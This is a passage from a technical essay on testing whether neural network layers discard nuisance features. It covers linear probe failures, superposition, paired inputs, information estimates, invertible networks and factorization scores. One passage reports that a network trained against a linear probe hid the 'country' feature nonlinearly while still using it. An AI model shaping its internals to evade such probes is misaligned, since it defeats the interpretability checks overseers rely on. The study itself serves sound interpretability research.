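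For a continuous nuisance n, the equivalence holds only for squared error. The best linear R² is then 0 exactly when every activation has zero covariance with n. A layer that holds only n² meets this condition if n is distributed symmetrically around 0, even though the square root of n² gives the magnitude of n.

The theorem applies to the whole population of images. In any finite sample the means differ slightly, so a failed probe is evidence that the true means are close. How close we can conclude they are depends on the amount of data.

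### Products and spreads

A representation can retain a lot of information about a nuisance even if its mean is the same for every value of the nuisance. For example, a network might decide whether a mark on a surface is a bump (u = 1) or a dent (u = −1). The nuisance is whether the light comes from above (n = 1) or below (n = −1). A bump has a bright top when lit from above and a dark top when lit from below, and a dent does the opposite. If v is 1 for a bright top and −1 for a dark one, then v = u·n.

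| Shape (u) | Light (n) | Top edge (v) |
|---|---|---|
| bump (1) | above (1) | bright (1) |
| bump (1) | below (−1) | dark (−1) |
| dent (−1) | above (1) | dark (−1) |
| dent (−1) | below (−1) | bright (1) |

Suppose a layer holds two activations, u and v = u·n, where n is the lighting and both u and n are either +1 or −1. If all four combinations of u and n are equally common, each activation is equally likely to be +1 or −1 under either lighting. The layer's mean is therefore (0, 0) under both, and a linear probe that minimises cross-entropy gives both activations zero weight and does no better than chance. But the layer retains the lighting exactly, because u·v = u²·n = n.

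Even here, a linear probe can beat chance on accuracy, though not on loss. A straight line can separate bumps with bright tops from the other three cases. A classifier that answers "above" for those bumps and "below" for everything else is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression doesn't find this line, because confident mistakes on dents lit from above would add too much to the loss.

A linear probe can detect the light if it is trained on each class separately. Among bumps alone, v equals n, so the probe scores 100%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same distinction between linear guardedness over a whole dataset and within each class of the task. Separate probes work here only because the light is combined with the label. If u were a property that nobody had labelled, the experimenter wouldn't know how to divide the images.

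A nuisance can also change the spread of the activations without changing their mean. Suppose each activation measures the difference in brightness between two neighbouring patches, and either patch is equally likely to be the brighter one, so the average difference is zero in any weather. Suppose also that the activations are normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 under cloud and 2 in direct sun, which casts hard shadows. A linear probe finds nothing, but a decoder that uses the size of a single activation and ignores its sign can tell sun from cloud 66% of the time, and one that adds up the squares of 100 independent activations is almost always right.

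A trained network can use this kind of code. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a puzzle about a small network that classifies short texts. The network receives each text as a vector of 384 numbers and passes it through five layers. It then answers eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text mentions food or a country, each with over 95% accuracy. At the second layer, which has 64 activations, linear probes for seven of the eight features have an AUROC of at least 0.995. The linear probe for countries scores 0.487, about the same as guessing, but a neural-network probe with one hidden layer scores 0.987.

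The layer stores food and country on nearly the same axis. Texts that mention food lie on one side of zero and the rest on the other, and texts that mention a country lie closer to zero. If the four combinations lay at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the country texts would be at −1 and 1 and the others at −3 and 3, so both groups would average 0. Squaring a text's position on the food axis predicts "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The two features occur independently in the data, so the shared axis doesn't reflect a correlation between them. A product of two of the other features, like the one in the bump example, doesn't explain the result either, since none of 63 logical combinations of pairs of them matched "country" on more than 51.2% of texts.

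Because the puzzle was to find the odd feature out, we can't infer from this network how often ordinary training produces such codes. Training against a linear probe can produce them, however. A follow-up experiment trained a linear classifier to read "country" from the activations while training the network to prevent this. The linear AUROC ended at 0.519 and the nonlinear one at 0.974, and the network still answered the country question correctly 95% of the time. Belrose and colleagues had suggested that networks might get around a ban on linear encoding in this way.

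### Many features in few dimensions

Superposition makes a linear probe less accurate but not useless. A layer with d activations has only d perpendicular directions, but it can store more than d features if their directions overlap. When few features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can still recover them by finding the small set that would produce the observed activations. A linear probe can't use the fact that few features are active, so it picks up some of every overlapping feature along with the one it is meant to read.

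The loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let h = Az, where h has d dimensions and z holds D uncorrelated features of equal variance. The best linear probe for feature i has R² = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ, where aᵢ is column i of A. These values sum to d across all features, so the average R² is d/D. This is 0.47 for 100 features in 47 dimensions, and about 0.004 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

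Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, therefore distinguish between features that a layer encodes linearly and features that a linear map can recover. They estimate that recovering a million features, of which 100 are active at once, takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical transformer layer has 4,096. Both estimates leave out constant factors, and in their simulations the nonlinear method needed about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives.

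One simulation mixed 100 features into 47 activations using random weights. Up to ten features were active in each example, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the task was to tell whether the strength of feature 1 exceeded 0.5. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during testing. A linear probe was right 68% of the time on these new combinations.

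Sparse coding was right 88% of the time. This method first learns a direction for each feature, then runs a separate search for each activation vector to find the few features that best reproduce it. A linear classifier then predicts the answer from those features. When given the true directions, sparse coding scored about 97% at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 features. But when it had to learn the directions, it did worse than the linear probe once there were thousands of features.

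The linear probe's 68% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so this layer does not linearly guard feature 1. Part of the shortfall also comes from the change in feature combinations, since a probe can learn to rely on features that accompanied feature 1 in training. Superposition is therefore a better explanation for a low score that is still above chance than for one at chance.

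Linear probes and sparse coding perform almost equally well on a real language model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared them on eight text-classification tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or a programming language, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the corrected version of their results, linear probes on the raw activations average 95.62% and sparse coding 95.79%, with sparse coding ahead on six tasks. These tasks don't withhold any combinations of features from training, so they can't reproduce the failure in the simulation. The results do suggest that linear probes miss little when the feature is prominent and the test data resemble the training data.

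### Faults in the experiment

Many probes fail for more ordinary reasons, such as too few training examples. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations with independent noise of variance 1, and the lighting shifts their mean vector by +1 or −1 along some direction. The best linear classifier is right 84% of the time. A probe that estimates the direction from the difference between the two class averages is right about 62% of the time when trained on 100 images and 83% when trained on 10,000.

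Too strong a penalty can hide a faint nuisance, as it did in the layer (s, εn). It can also keep the loss high when the predictions are accurate. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a two-class classifier that always gives the correct answer a probability slightly above one half. If that probability is 0.51, the accuracy is 100%, but the cross-entropy is 0.97 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. A heavily penalised probe can give similar probabilities, so it helps to report accuracy or AUROC as well as the loss.

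The probe may also be in the wrong place. In BERT, linear probes predict parts of speech best from the earlier layers, but when Belrose and colleagues erased this information from one layer at a time, the model's accuracy fell most at layer 11. A low score at one layer is therefore weak evidence about what other layers contain or use. Transformers also keep a separate vector for each word or image patch. In a language model that processes text from left to right, the vector at a given word can't contain information from the words after it, even if the model represents those words well at later positions.

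Finally, the experimenter may have coded the target badly. Suppose a layer stores the direction of a lamp as (cos θ, sin θ), with all directions equally likely. A linear probe for the angle θ, in degrees, reaches an R² of only 0.61, because 179° and −179° are almost the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the scale. Probes for cos θ and sin θ both reach 1. A probe does even worse if the target is whether the direction is "mostly horizontal" or "mostly vertical". Opposite directions always fall in the same group, so both groups have a mean of zero and the layer linearly guards the label, even though it specifies the direction exactly.

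A positive control reveals several of these faults. For instance, if the nuisance is overall brightness, the same probe should succeed on the raw pixels with the same number of images and penalty, because brightness is just the average of the pixel values. If the probe also fails on the pixels, the set-up is probably at fault.

### Could later layers use what the probe missed?

One defence of linear probes is that a nuisance feature they fail to detect is harmless even if the network retains it, because a later linear readout couldn't use it either. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, earlier work on erasure relied on this argument, sometimes explicitly.

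Equal means guarantee that a linear readout's average score doesn't depend on the nuisance, but its decisions still can. Suppose a readout answers "cup" when its score is above zero. For pictures of cups, the score averages 2 in any weather, with a standard deviation of 1 under cloud and 2 in direct sun. The readout then misses 2% of cups under cloud and 16% in the sun. The light affects how often the network is right, even though no linear probe can detect it in the layer.

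A readout with several classes can reveal the nuisance through its predicted labels even when a linear probe fails to find it. Ravfogel and colleagues define log-linear guardedness as the condition that a softmax classifier with linear scores can extract almost no usable information about a variable. A later classifier's scores are also linear in the representation, so they reveal no more than the probe did, but choosing the highest of several scores is a nonlinear step. In the bump-and-dent layer, a four-class classifier can use the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), each of which gives the highest score in one quadrant. The predicted class therefore identifies the quadrant, which in turn identifies the light.

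They tested this on BERT's vectors for short biographies. They first used a linear method to remove gender until linear classifiers predicted it at most 2% better than always guessing the majority. They then trained a second set of classifiers on labels chosen only to reveal gender. With four to eight labels, these classifiers recovered almost all the information about gender. This shows that such labellings exist, but not that a classifier trained for an ordinary task would learn one. In their experiments with two classes, ordinary profession classifiers revealed much less about gender than classifiers trained to reveal it.

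Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a guarantee for two classes. Suppose each lighting condition makes up half the data and no linear classifier predicts the light with an accuracy more than ε above 50%. Then, for any two-class linear classifier, the differences in how often it gives each label under the two conditions add up to at most 4ε, so its labels are nearly independent of the light when ε is small. The guarantee depends on accuracy, so a probe with no advantage in cross-entropy isn't enough. In the bump-and-dent layer, the best linear classifier is 25 points above chance, so the bound is 1. The classifier that picks out bumps with bright tops reaches this bound, because it picks out half the images lit from above and none lit from below.

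The defence is weakest in the middle of a network, where the next step is rarely a linear readout. Most networks apply a nonlinear function after each weighted sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two such units are enough to recover the light from the bump-and-dent layer:

n = ReLU(u + v) + ReLU(−u − v) − 1

This is compatible with the theorem of Saurez and colleagues that a linear probe can find any feature that later computation reads linearly. Each unit reads u + v linearly, and a probe could find u + v. The light does not become linearly readable until one step later. The puzzle network must do something similar, since its later layers answer the country question correctly from a layer where the linear probe is at chance.

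Belrose and colleagues argue that if no predictor in a given family can predict a variable from a layer's activations better than a constant guess, the network can't use the variable either, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the network. Linear probes may come close to meeting this condition at the last layer before a two-class output. At earlier layers, the rest of the network can compute functions of the activations that no linear probe can.

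## What would show that a nuisance has really been discarded?

An experimenter can test directly whether a layer has discarded a nuisance by changing only the nuisance in the input and comparing the layer's activations. This requires no probe, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess how the layer might encode the nuisance. When images that differ only in the nuisance aren't available, researchers estimate how much information the activations carry about it or try to reconstruct the input from them. Both methods can miss a nuisance that the layer has retained.

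### Comparing paired inputs

With rendering software the test is simple. The experimenter renders a cup under one lamp, moves the lamp, renders the cup again, and subtracts one activation vector from the other:

d = h(cup, lamp 1) − h(cup, lamp 2)

If d is zero for every object and every pair of lamp positions, the layer has discarded the lamp's position for those scenes. A single pair with a real difference refutes the claim, so the largest difference matters more than the average. For example, a layer that responds to the lamp's position only when the object is shiny could have a very small average difference.

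Paired inputs also expose nuisances that linear probes miss, such as the light in the bump-and-dent layer. If the layer's activations differ between the paired inputs, the layer hasn't discarded the nuisance, but the nuisance may not be decodable from them, as h = u ⊕ n illustrates. A zero difference applies only to the range tested. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(n − 5) outputs zero at every light level up to n = 5 and a positive value above that.

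Rounding can make two representations differ slightly even when the true difference is zero. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds each result by up to about 6 parts in 100 million, and the errors build up over many layers. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) ran photographs forward through a 300-layer network and back through its exact inverse, and the photographs came back with an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶. A relative difference of that size between two representations may therefore be rounding. Repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic should show whether it is, because rounding errors shrink by a factor of several hundred million while real differences stay about the same.

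Some networks also add random noise to their activations. Suppose the noise in one activation has standard deviation β, and switching between two lights shifts that activation by d. From a single run, the best possible guess about which light was on is right 84% of the time if d = 2β, but only 52% of the time if d = 0.1β. Later layers receive the activation from only that run, so a small enough shift is practically lost to them. Without noise, later layers can amplify any difference that survives rounding, as with the layer (s, 0.01n). Scores that compare the variance due to lighting with the variance due to other properties measure how much of the lighting's effect remains, but a low score doesn't show that the network has discarded it completely.

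The comparison must also cover the whole layer, whereas much of the literature on invariance concerns single units. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, credit Goodfellow and colleagues with the first tests of how units respond to known changes such as translation, rotation and scaling. To find invariances that nobody has specified in advance, their own method searches for a batch of images that all activate one unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. In one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, they could make the images at least twice and up to 100 times as different while keeping average activation above 90% of its maximum. All 256 units in the layer were more invariant than those of an untrained copy.

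A layer can contain many invariant units and still retain the nuisance. Cadena and colleagues illustrate unit invariance with a model of cells in the visual cortex that respond to stripes. Two filters, tuned to stripes a quarter of a cycle apart, respond with A cos φ and A sin φ, where A is the contrast and φ is the position of the stripes within a cycle. The sum of their squares is A², whatever the value of φ. A layer that holds only this sum has discarded the stripes' position, but a layer that also holds A cos φ has not. The tolerance for calling a unit invariant also matters, because many units that each vary by a few per cent with the nuisance can together identify it.

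### Why natural pairs are hard to find

A photographer can relight a cup in a studio, but can't photograph the same bird in the same pose first on water and then on land. Cutting the bird out and pasting it onto a new background leaves traces along its outline that a network may respond to.

Learned image editors have a similar problem. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, trained a model to change one attribute of a face at a time, such as glasses, age or hair colour. They then measured how far each edit moved the output of FaceNet, a face-recognition network. FaceNet was especially sensitive to gender and glasses, which suggests that it may fail to recognise people who have just put glasses on. But changing the gender also changed the length of the hair, and making a face older made its hair thin and white. Rombach and colleagues count this in the model's favour,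 because the edited faces look natural. In a test of invariance it is a flaw, because the original and edited faces should differ only in the attribute being tested.

An unintended change between the two images can make an invariant layer look sensitive to the nuisance, but it is unlikely to cancel a real difference exactly. Imperfect pairs are therefore better evidence that a layer has discarded the nuisance than that it has kept it, provided the edit really changed the nuisance. Running the face through the editor without changing any attribute gives a baseline for the distortion the editor adds.

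### Measuring information instead

Without pairs, a researcher can try to estimate the mutual information I(h; n). If it were zero at one layer, it would also be zero at later layers, unless a skip connection brought the nuisance back. Achille and Soatto point out that in ResNets, which have many skip connections, blocks of layers form a simple chain, though single layers do not. A researcher would therefore measure at the end of a block, where the skip connection has rejoined the main path.

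Even if I(h; n) were exactly zero, that would show only that h and n are independent. The representation h = u ⊕ n meets that condition but still changes with n. The right measure of discarding is I(h; n | u), the information h provides about n when everything else about the scene, u, is already known. For h = u ⊕ n it is 1 bit. Estimating it requires images in which n varies while u stays fixed, so pairs are still needed.

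A deeper problem is that mutual information, like the score of an unregularised probe, ignores the size of a feature's effect on an activation. Suppose an activation equals 0.5 + εn, where n is 1 under one lighting condition and −1 under the other, and nothing else affects it. The table shows how much information the activation carries about the lighting in three cases: when it is measured exactly, when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added, and when it is sorted into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.

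| ε | Exact | With noise | In 30 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 bit | 1.00 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.49 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.001 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits | 0 bits |
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The exact value jumps from 0 to 1 bit as soon as ε is above zero. If the light varied continuously, the exact value would be infinite, because a real number can encode another to any number of decimal places. Binning makes the value finite but introduces errors. At ε = 0.01, the two activations, 0.49 and 0.51, share a bin, so the layer seems to have discarded the light. If the activation were centred on 0 instead, −0.01 and 0.01 would fall on opposite sides of a bin edge and the result would be 1 bit.

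### Does training compress representations?

These problems were central to a dispute about whether ordinary training makes networks discard irrelevant information. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) argued in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that it does. They trained small networks, with up to seven hidden layers of 2 to 12 units, on 4,096 patterns of twelve binary values. Each pattern represented twelve points on a sphere, and rotating it didn't change its label, so rotation was a nuisance. Grouping the patterns that are rotations of one another gives 64 groups. A layer that discarded rotation would need at most 6 bits to record the group, whereas identifying the exact pattern takes 12.

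The units used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted the activations into 30 bins and tracked the information between the input and each layer during training. They reported that the layers gained information about the labels in a short first phase, then slowly lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. They believed this compression largely explained the absence of overfitting.

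Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with other activation functions. According to *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), they saw compression only with functions that level off, such as tanh, and usually not with ReLU. They rejected the claim that compression is a universal phase of training, but did not rule out that it sometimes occurs.

A single tanh unit shows how binning can produce the effect. Suppose the inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3 and the unit computes tanh(wx). At w = 0.1, its outputs are about −0.29, −0.10, 0.10 and 0.29, which fall into four different bins, so the estimate is 2 bits. If training raises w to 5, all four outputs lie within 0.0001 of −1 or 1. They then fill only two bins, and the estimate drops to 1 bit. But the exact information is still 2 bits, because tanh never maps two different numbers to the same value. A ReLU unit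 does lose information, because it maps both −3 and −1 to exactly 0, while its outputs for 1 and 3 move further apart as w grows.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a general argument. In a deterministic network with activation functions like tanh, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite if the inputs are continuous. For a finite dataset it is constant, because for almost any weights each input gets its own vector. Neither value can fall during training, so the earlier curves must have come from the binning. The binned estimate measures clustering, and it falls when the representations of different inputs move close enough together to share bins.

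Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, in both training and use, so that the information they measured could really change. A network for reading handwritten digits made 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but 2,200 at 0.5. The information fell during training in some noisy networks but not in others, and it always followed how tightly inputs of the same class clustered. They also found evidence that this compression may not be what makes networks generalise. Their estimator has guarantees, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of units. In one small example the theory called for 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

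Later reports are still mixed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression in some ReLU networks, and *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists a report of compression in a ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs. But *Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes a study of infinitely wide networks that found no compression phase. Such disagreement would be expected if the estimates track clustering, because clustering depends on the network and its apparent extent depends on the bin width.

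A fall in binned information about a nuisance is evidence that images differing in the nuisance have moved closer together. It isn't evidence that the layer has discarded the nuisance, because the images' activations may still differ. The exception is a quantized network, where activations can take only a limited set of values. If there is one bin for each value, binning loses no information, and two inputs that fall in the same bins are identical for every later layer.

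### Training a discriminator

Binning every unit is hopeless in a layer with thousands of them. Achille and Soatto instead estimate I(h; n) with a second network, a discriminator. They give it pairs of a representation and a nuisance. In half the pairs the nuisance is the one that was in the image, and in the other half it comes from a different image. If D is the discriminator's probability that a pair is mismatched, the estimate is

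I(h; n) ≈ average of log[(1 − D)/D] over the matched pairs

The estimate would be exact with a perfect discriminator. If the layer contains no information about the nuisance, D is always ½, so the estimate is log 1 = 0.

One experiment tested the method on handwritten digits partly covered by ten small squares at random positions, with the pattern of squares as the nuisance. A term in the training loss limited how much information the classifier's weights could hold, and noise in the weights let the layer's information fall gradually. As the limit tightened, the last convolutional layer's estimated information about the squares fell, while its information about the digit stayed constant. This supports the claim that limiting the information in the weights makes the layer less sensitive to the squares.

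The method is much weaker as a test of whether a layer has discarded a nuisance completely. Achille and Soatto say it offers no guarantees on the quality of the approximation. A discriminator that has learned nothing outputs ½ every time, so failed training looks the same as perfect invariance. The estimate can also be too high. If the right output for a pair is D = 0.2 and an overconfident discriminator gives 0.01, the pair contributes log 99 instead of log 4. A discriminator that reliably identifies mismatched pairs on new images does show that the layer retains the nuisance, as a successful nonlinear probe would.

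### Reconstructing the input

Another approach is to turn a representation back into an image and see whether the nuisance is still there. Mahendran and Vedaldi start from an arbitrary image and adjust it by gradient descent until its representation matches the original one, with a penalty that favours natural-looking images. Dosovitskiy and Brox train a second network to produce the image from the representation. According to the *i-RevNet* article, both found that images become harder to recover from deeper layers, and the approximate reconstructions suggested growing invariance to geometry and lighting.

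A reconstruction may be poor because the layer lost the detail or because the method failed to extract it. A good reconstruction can also mislead, because the method fills in whatever the layer lacks with details typical of such images. A reconstructed beach may have a blue sky only because beaches usually do. If the reconstructed sky turns grey when the sky in the original photograph does, and nothing else in the photograph changes, that is evidence that the layer retains the sky's colour.

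Rombach and colleagues argue that both methods produce one image where many are possible. If a layer has discarded the background colour, then red, green and blue versions of the picture all have the same representation. A network trained to reconstruct the picture by minimising squared error would output a muddy average of them. Rombach and colleagues instead sample many images for the same representation, and infer that the layer retains the features that stay constant across the samples and has discarded those that vary.

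The sampler has two learned parts. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short code that it can decode back into the image. An invertible network then converts the code into a vector v, given the layer's representation h. Training pushes v towards standard Gaussian noise that is independent of h, so that v contains the information in the code that is missing from h. To generate new images, the sampler keeps h fixed, draws new random values of v, runs the network backwards to get new codes, and decodes them with the autoencoder.

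Rombach and colleagues tested this on a small classifier, SqueezeNet, trained to recognise digits whose foreground and background colours were random. Before training, the layer they examined held mostly the background colour. They then compared two points during training:

| Share of variation explained by the layer | After 4,000 steps | After 36,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2.57% | 36.08% |
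| Background colour | 38.44% | 2.76% |

At the earlier point, the samples kept the original's background colour while the digit varied, and at the later point they kept the digit while the background varied. As Rombach and colleagues note, the network could have left the colour in place and separated the digits at the final layer, so this is evidence that training removed most of the colour before the decision. It doesn't show complete removal, because the remaining 2.76% could be a real trace of colour in the layer or an error in the sampler.

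An inaccurate sampler can also lead to the wrong conclusion. If it misses a faint trace of the nuisance in h, its samples will vary in the nuisance and the layer will appear to have discarded it. Realistic samples can still have the wrong representation. Given only AlexNet's class probabilities, the sampler scored 27.4 on a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, and a reconstruction network of Dosovitskiy and Brox's type scored 352.6, but that measure doesn't check the samples' representations. Running each sample through the original network is a more relevant check. If the samples differ only in background colour and all give the same h, they are the kind of pairs that the direct test requires.

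### High accuracy with nothing discarded

Perhaps a network has to discard nuisances to classify well, in which case good performance would itself be evidence. The i-RevNet rules this out. Jacobsen and colleagues built it so that every layer up to the last convolution is invertible. Each block splits its input into two halves, (p, q), and computes

(p, q) → (q, p + F(q))

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions. If F(q) = q², for example, the block turns (3, 2) into (2, 7). To undo this, take 2 as q, compute F(2) = 4, and subtract it from 7 to get p = 3. F itself doesn't have to be invertible. The full network also rearranges pixels into channels between some blocks, which loses nothing either.

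| Network | Error on ImageNet | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.7% | 26 million |
| i-RevNet, wider layers | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, layers the size of the image | 26.7% | 29 million |

The i-RevNet loses information only after the last convolution, when it averages each channel over the image, applies a ReLU and projects the result onto the 1,000 classes. Up to that point, the image and every nuisance in it can be recovered to within rounding error. High accuracy therefore can't show that a hidden layer has discarded anything. Ordinary networks may still discard some nuisances, because they contain steps such as pooling that can lose information, so each network needs its own test.

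Jacobsen and colleagues also found that the i-RevNet shrinks most of this unwanted detail. Around a typical photograph, 1,000 directions out of roughly 150,000 accounted for 80% of the final representation's response to small changes, and 10,000 accounted for 97%. Simple classifiers trained on successive layers improved with depth much as they did on a ResNet.

This makes the i-RevNet a useful control for the other methods. Its hidden layers retain every nuisance, though many at a very small scale, so any result indicating that those layers have discarded a nuisance is wrong.

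### Invariance to the wrong things

A network can also be invariant to changes that ought to affect its answer. In an example from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), the task is to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. A classifier that measures the point's distance from the centre using only the first 99 coordinates, and compares it with 5.5, can reach perfect accuracy. But if you move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only its last coordinate, the classifier's answer won't change.

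To look for the same fault in image classifiers, they made a network that is invertible all the way to its output. On ImageNet, 1,000 of the final coordinates are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining coordinates from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. They could combine almost any image content with any set of scores. The network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of ordinary classifiers such as ResNet-18 (30.4%), so poor training doesn't explain the result. A search by gradient descent produced the same failure in a standard ResNet-152, though the scores matched only approximately.

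On handwritten digits, a new classifier trained only on the ignored coordinates had an error rate of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the original scores. Those coordinates therefore also contained the information needed to identify the digit, although the network did not use them to classify it.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. They demonstrated this with images of digits that had one extra pixel whose position indicated the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of images once the pixel was removed, although the digits were intact. They then added a loss term that penalises any information about the label in the ignored coordinates. With this term, the error rate of their invertible network fell from 57.1% to 34.7%.

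The composite images combine scores and leftover coordinates that may never occur together in real photographs, so they provide little evidence of how often the fault matters in normal use. But they show why a test of invariance should also check selectivity, using a second set of pairs in which the nuisance stays fixed and the core feature changes.

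## How can one measure how much of a nuisance remains and where it lies?

Researchers measure how much of a nuisance remains in a layer, and where it lies, by splitting the variance of the layer's activations into the part that the nuisance causes and the part that everything else causes. Lighting, for example, may account for most of the variance or for a ten-thousandth of it. It may also move the activations along directions of its own or along the directions that distinguish one object from another.

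### Scores for size and overlap

Lindsey and Issa use one score for how little the nuisance moves the layer and another for how well its effects stay apart from those of other variables:

invariance = 1 − var(nuisance) / var(all)

factorization = 1 − var(nuisance, within the other variables' subspace) / var(nuisance)

The experimenter computes var(nuisance) by making several variants of each scene that differ only in the nuisance, summing the variances of all the activations across these variants, and averaging the sums over many scenes. Var(all) is the same sum of variances over the whole set of images. The experimenter finds the other variables' subspace by first averaging each scene's activations over its variants, which removes most of the nuisance's effect. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds perpendicular directions in order of how much these averages vary along them. The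 subspace is spanned by the first few directions, which together account for 90% of the variance.

Suppose a layer's total variance is 10 and the nuisance causes 2 of it, of which 0.2 lies in the other variables' subspace. Invariance is then 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and factorization is 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9. The nuisance causes 20% of the layer's variance, and 90% of that share lies along directions the other variables hardly use.

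The table applies both scores to the reflectance example, with s and n independent and each of variance 1.

| Layer | R² of an unregularised linear probe for n | Invariance | Factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s) | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| (s, 0.01n) | 1 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| (s, n) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (s + n, n) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| (s + n, 10n) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Factorization is 0.5 for a layer that encodes (s + n, n), because half of the variance that illumination causes lies along the reflectance axis. It is 1 for a layer that encodes (s, n), because none of that variance lies along the reflectance axis. An unregularised probe gives both layers the same score.

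The scores depend on the scale of each activation. The last row shows this with the layer (s + n, n) after its second number is multiplied by 10. A reader can divide its weight on that number by 10 and compute the same output, yet factorization rises from 0.5 to 0.99 because most of the variance due to illumination is now in the second number. Subtracting the second number from the first in (s + n, n) gives (s, n), which has a factorization of 1. Rotating the layer changes neither score, since rotations preserve lengths and angles, so the scores don't depend on which neurons carry the nuisance.

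The 90% threshold is also a choice. Lindsey and Issa check their results with a second version of factorization that has no threshold:

factorization = 1 − tr(CₙCₒ) / √(tr(Cₙ²) tr(Cₒ²))

Here Cₙ is the covariance matrix of the activations when only the nuisance varies, Cₒ is the covariance matrix when everything else varies, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This version also gives 1 for (s, n) and 0.5 for (s + n, n).

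Large layers can get high factorization scores by chance. If the nuisance moves the activations in a random direction, the expected overlap with an m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional layer is m/d. With m = 20, factorization would average 0.8 in a layer of 100 activations and 0.99 in a layer of 2,048. A score of 0.95 means little without a baseline, such as an untrained network or data with shuffled labels.

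### Lighting, background, pose and viewpoint

Lindsey and Issa measured these scores in a library of image networks. They started from 100 scenes, each an object pasted onto a natural background, and made 10 variants of each scene for each of four nuisances, or 4,000 images. They varied the background by swapping in other photographs, and the pose by rotating the object up to 90 degrees either way about three axes and by moving and resizing it. They varied "viewpoint" by taking random crops containing 20% to 100% of the picture, and "lighting" by randomly changing the finished picture's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. These lighting changes did not move shadows or highlights, so they were closer to applying a colour filter than to changing the light source.

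The library included networks trained to classify objects (AlexNet and ResNets), to produce similar vectors for altered copies of the same picture (SimCLR and MoCo), or to do other tasks without labels, such as adding colour to grey images. Most used the ResNet-50 architecture, and one ResNet-50 with random weights was the untrained baseline.

In the final layer before the output, trained networks factorized all four nuisances better than the baseline. Training typically raised invariance to background and lighting but lowered invariance to pose and viewpoint. Training therefore doesn't make networks discard every nuisance, even approximately.

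The invariance score depends on a factor's share of the total variance, so it can fall even when a layer responds to that factor exactly as before. Suppose the total variance is 10, of which the background causes 6 and pose causes 1. If training cuts the background's part to 1 and changes nothing else, the total falls to 5 and invariance to pose drops from 0.9 to 0.8. The mixed result shows that pose and viewpoint account for a larger share of the variance in trained layers, which doesn't necessarily mean that those layers respond to them more strongly.

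Factorization divides by the nuisance's own variance, so it avoids this problem, but untrained networks may also score low because their activations fill few dimensions. Kutluozen and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions filled with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. On three sets of rendered images, the ratio was between 1.1 and 3.1 for an untrained ResNet-50 and between 6.7 and 19.2 for a trained one. When nearly all the variance lies in one or two dimensions, different nuisances almost inevitably overlap, so some of the rise in factorization with training may occur simply because the activations spread over more dimensions.

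Lindsey and Issa also compared the networks with 12 datasets of brain recordings and behaviour from monkeys and humans. Networks that factorized the four nuisances more strongly tended to predict these data better, and the pattern held among the ResNet-50s alone. Invariance to background and lighting had a similar association, but invariance to pose and viewpoint had none or a negative one. Factorization helped predict how well a network matched the data even when its object-classification accuracy was already known, so the association isn't just a by-product of accuracy. Lindsey and Issa acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't train any network to factorize more and check whether it became more brain-like. They also describe their choice of the four nuisances as somewhat arbitrary.

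### When overlap destroys information

An experiment tested the effect of factorization more directly, using recordings from monkeys that had seen 64 objects in different poses on different backgrounds. The recordings came from 128 sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, and 128 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later one. Both factorization and invariance were higher in IT than in V4.

Lindsey and Issa then edited the recordings. They split each response x into the average response to that object, x̄, and the deviation from it. They rotated the averages with a matrix R and put the deviations back unchanged:

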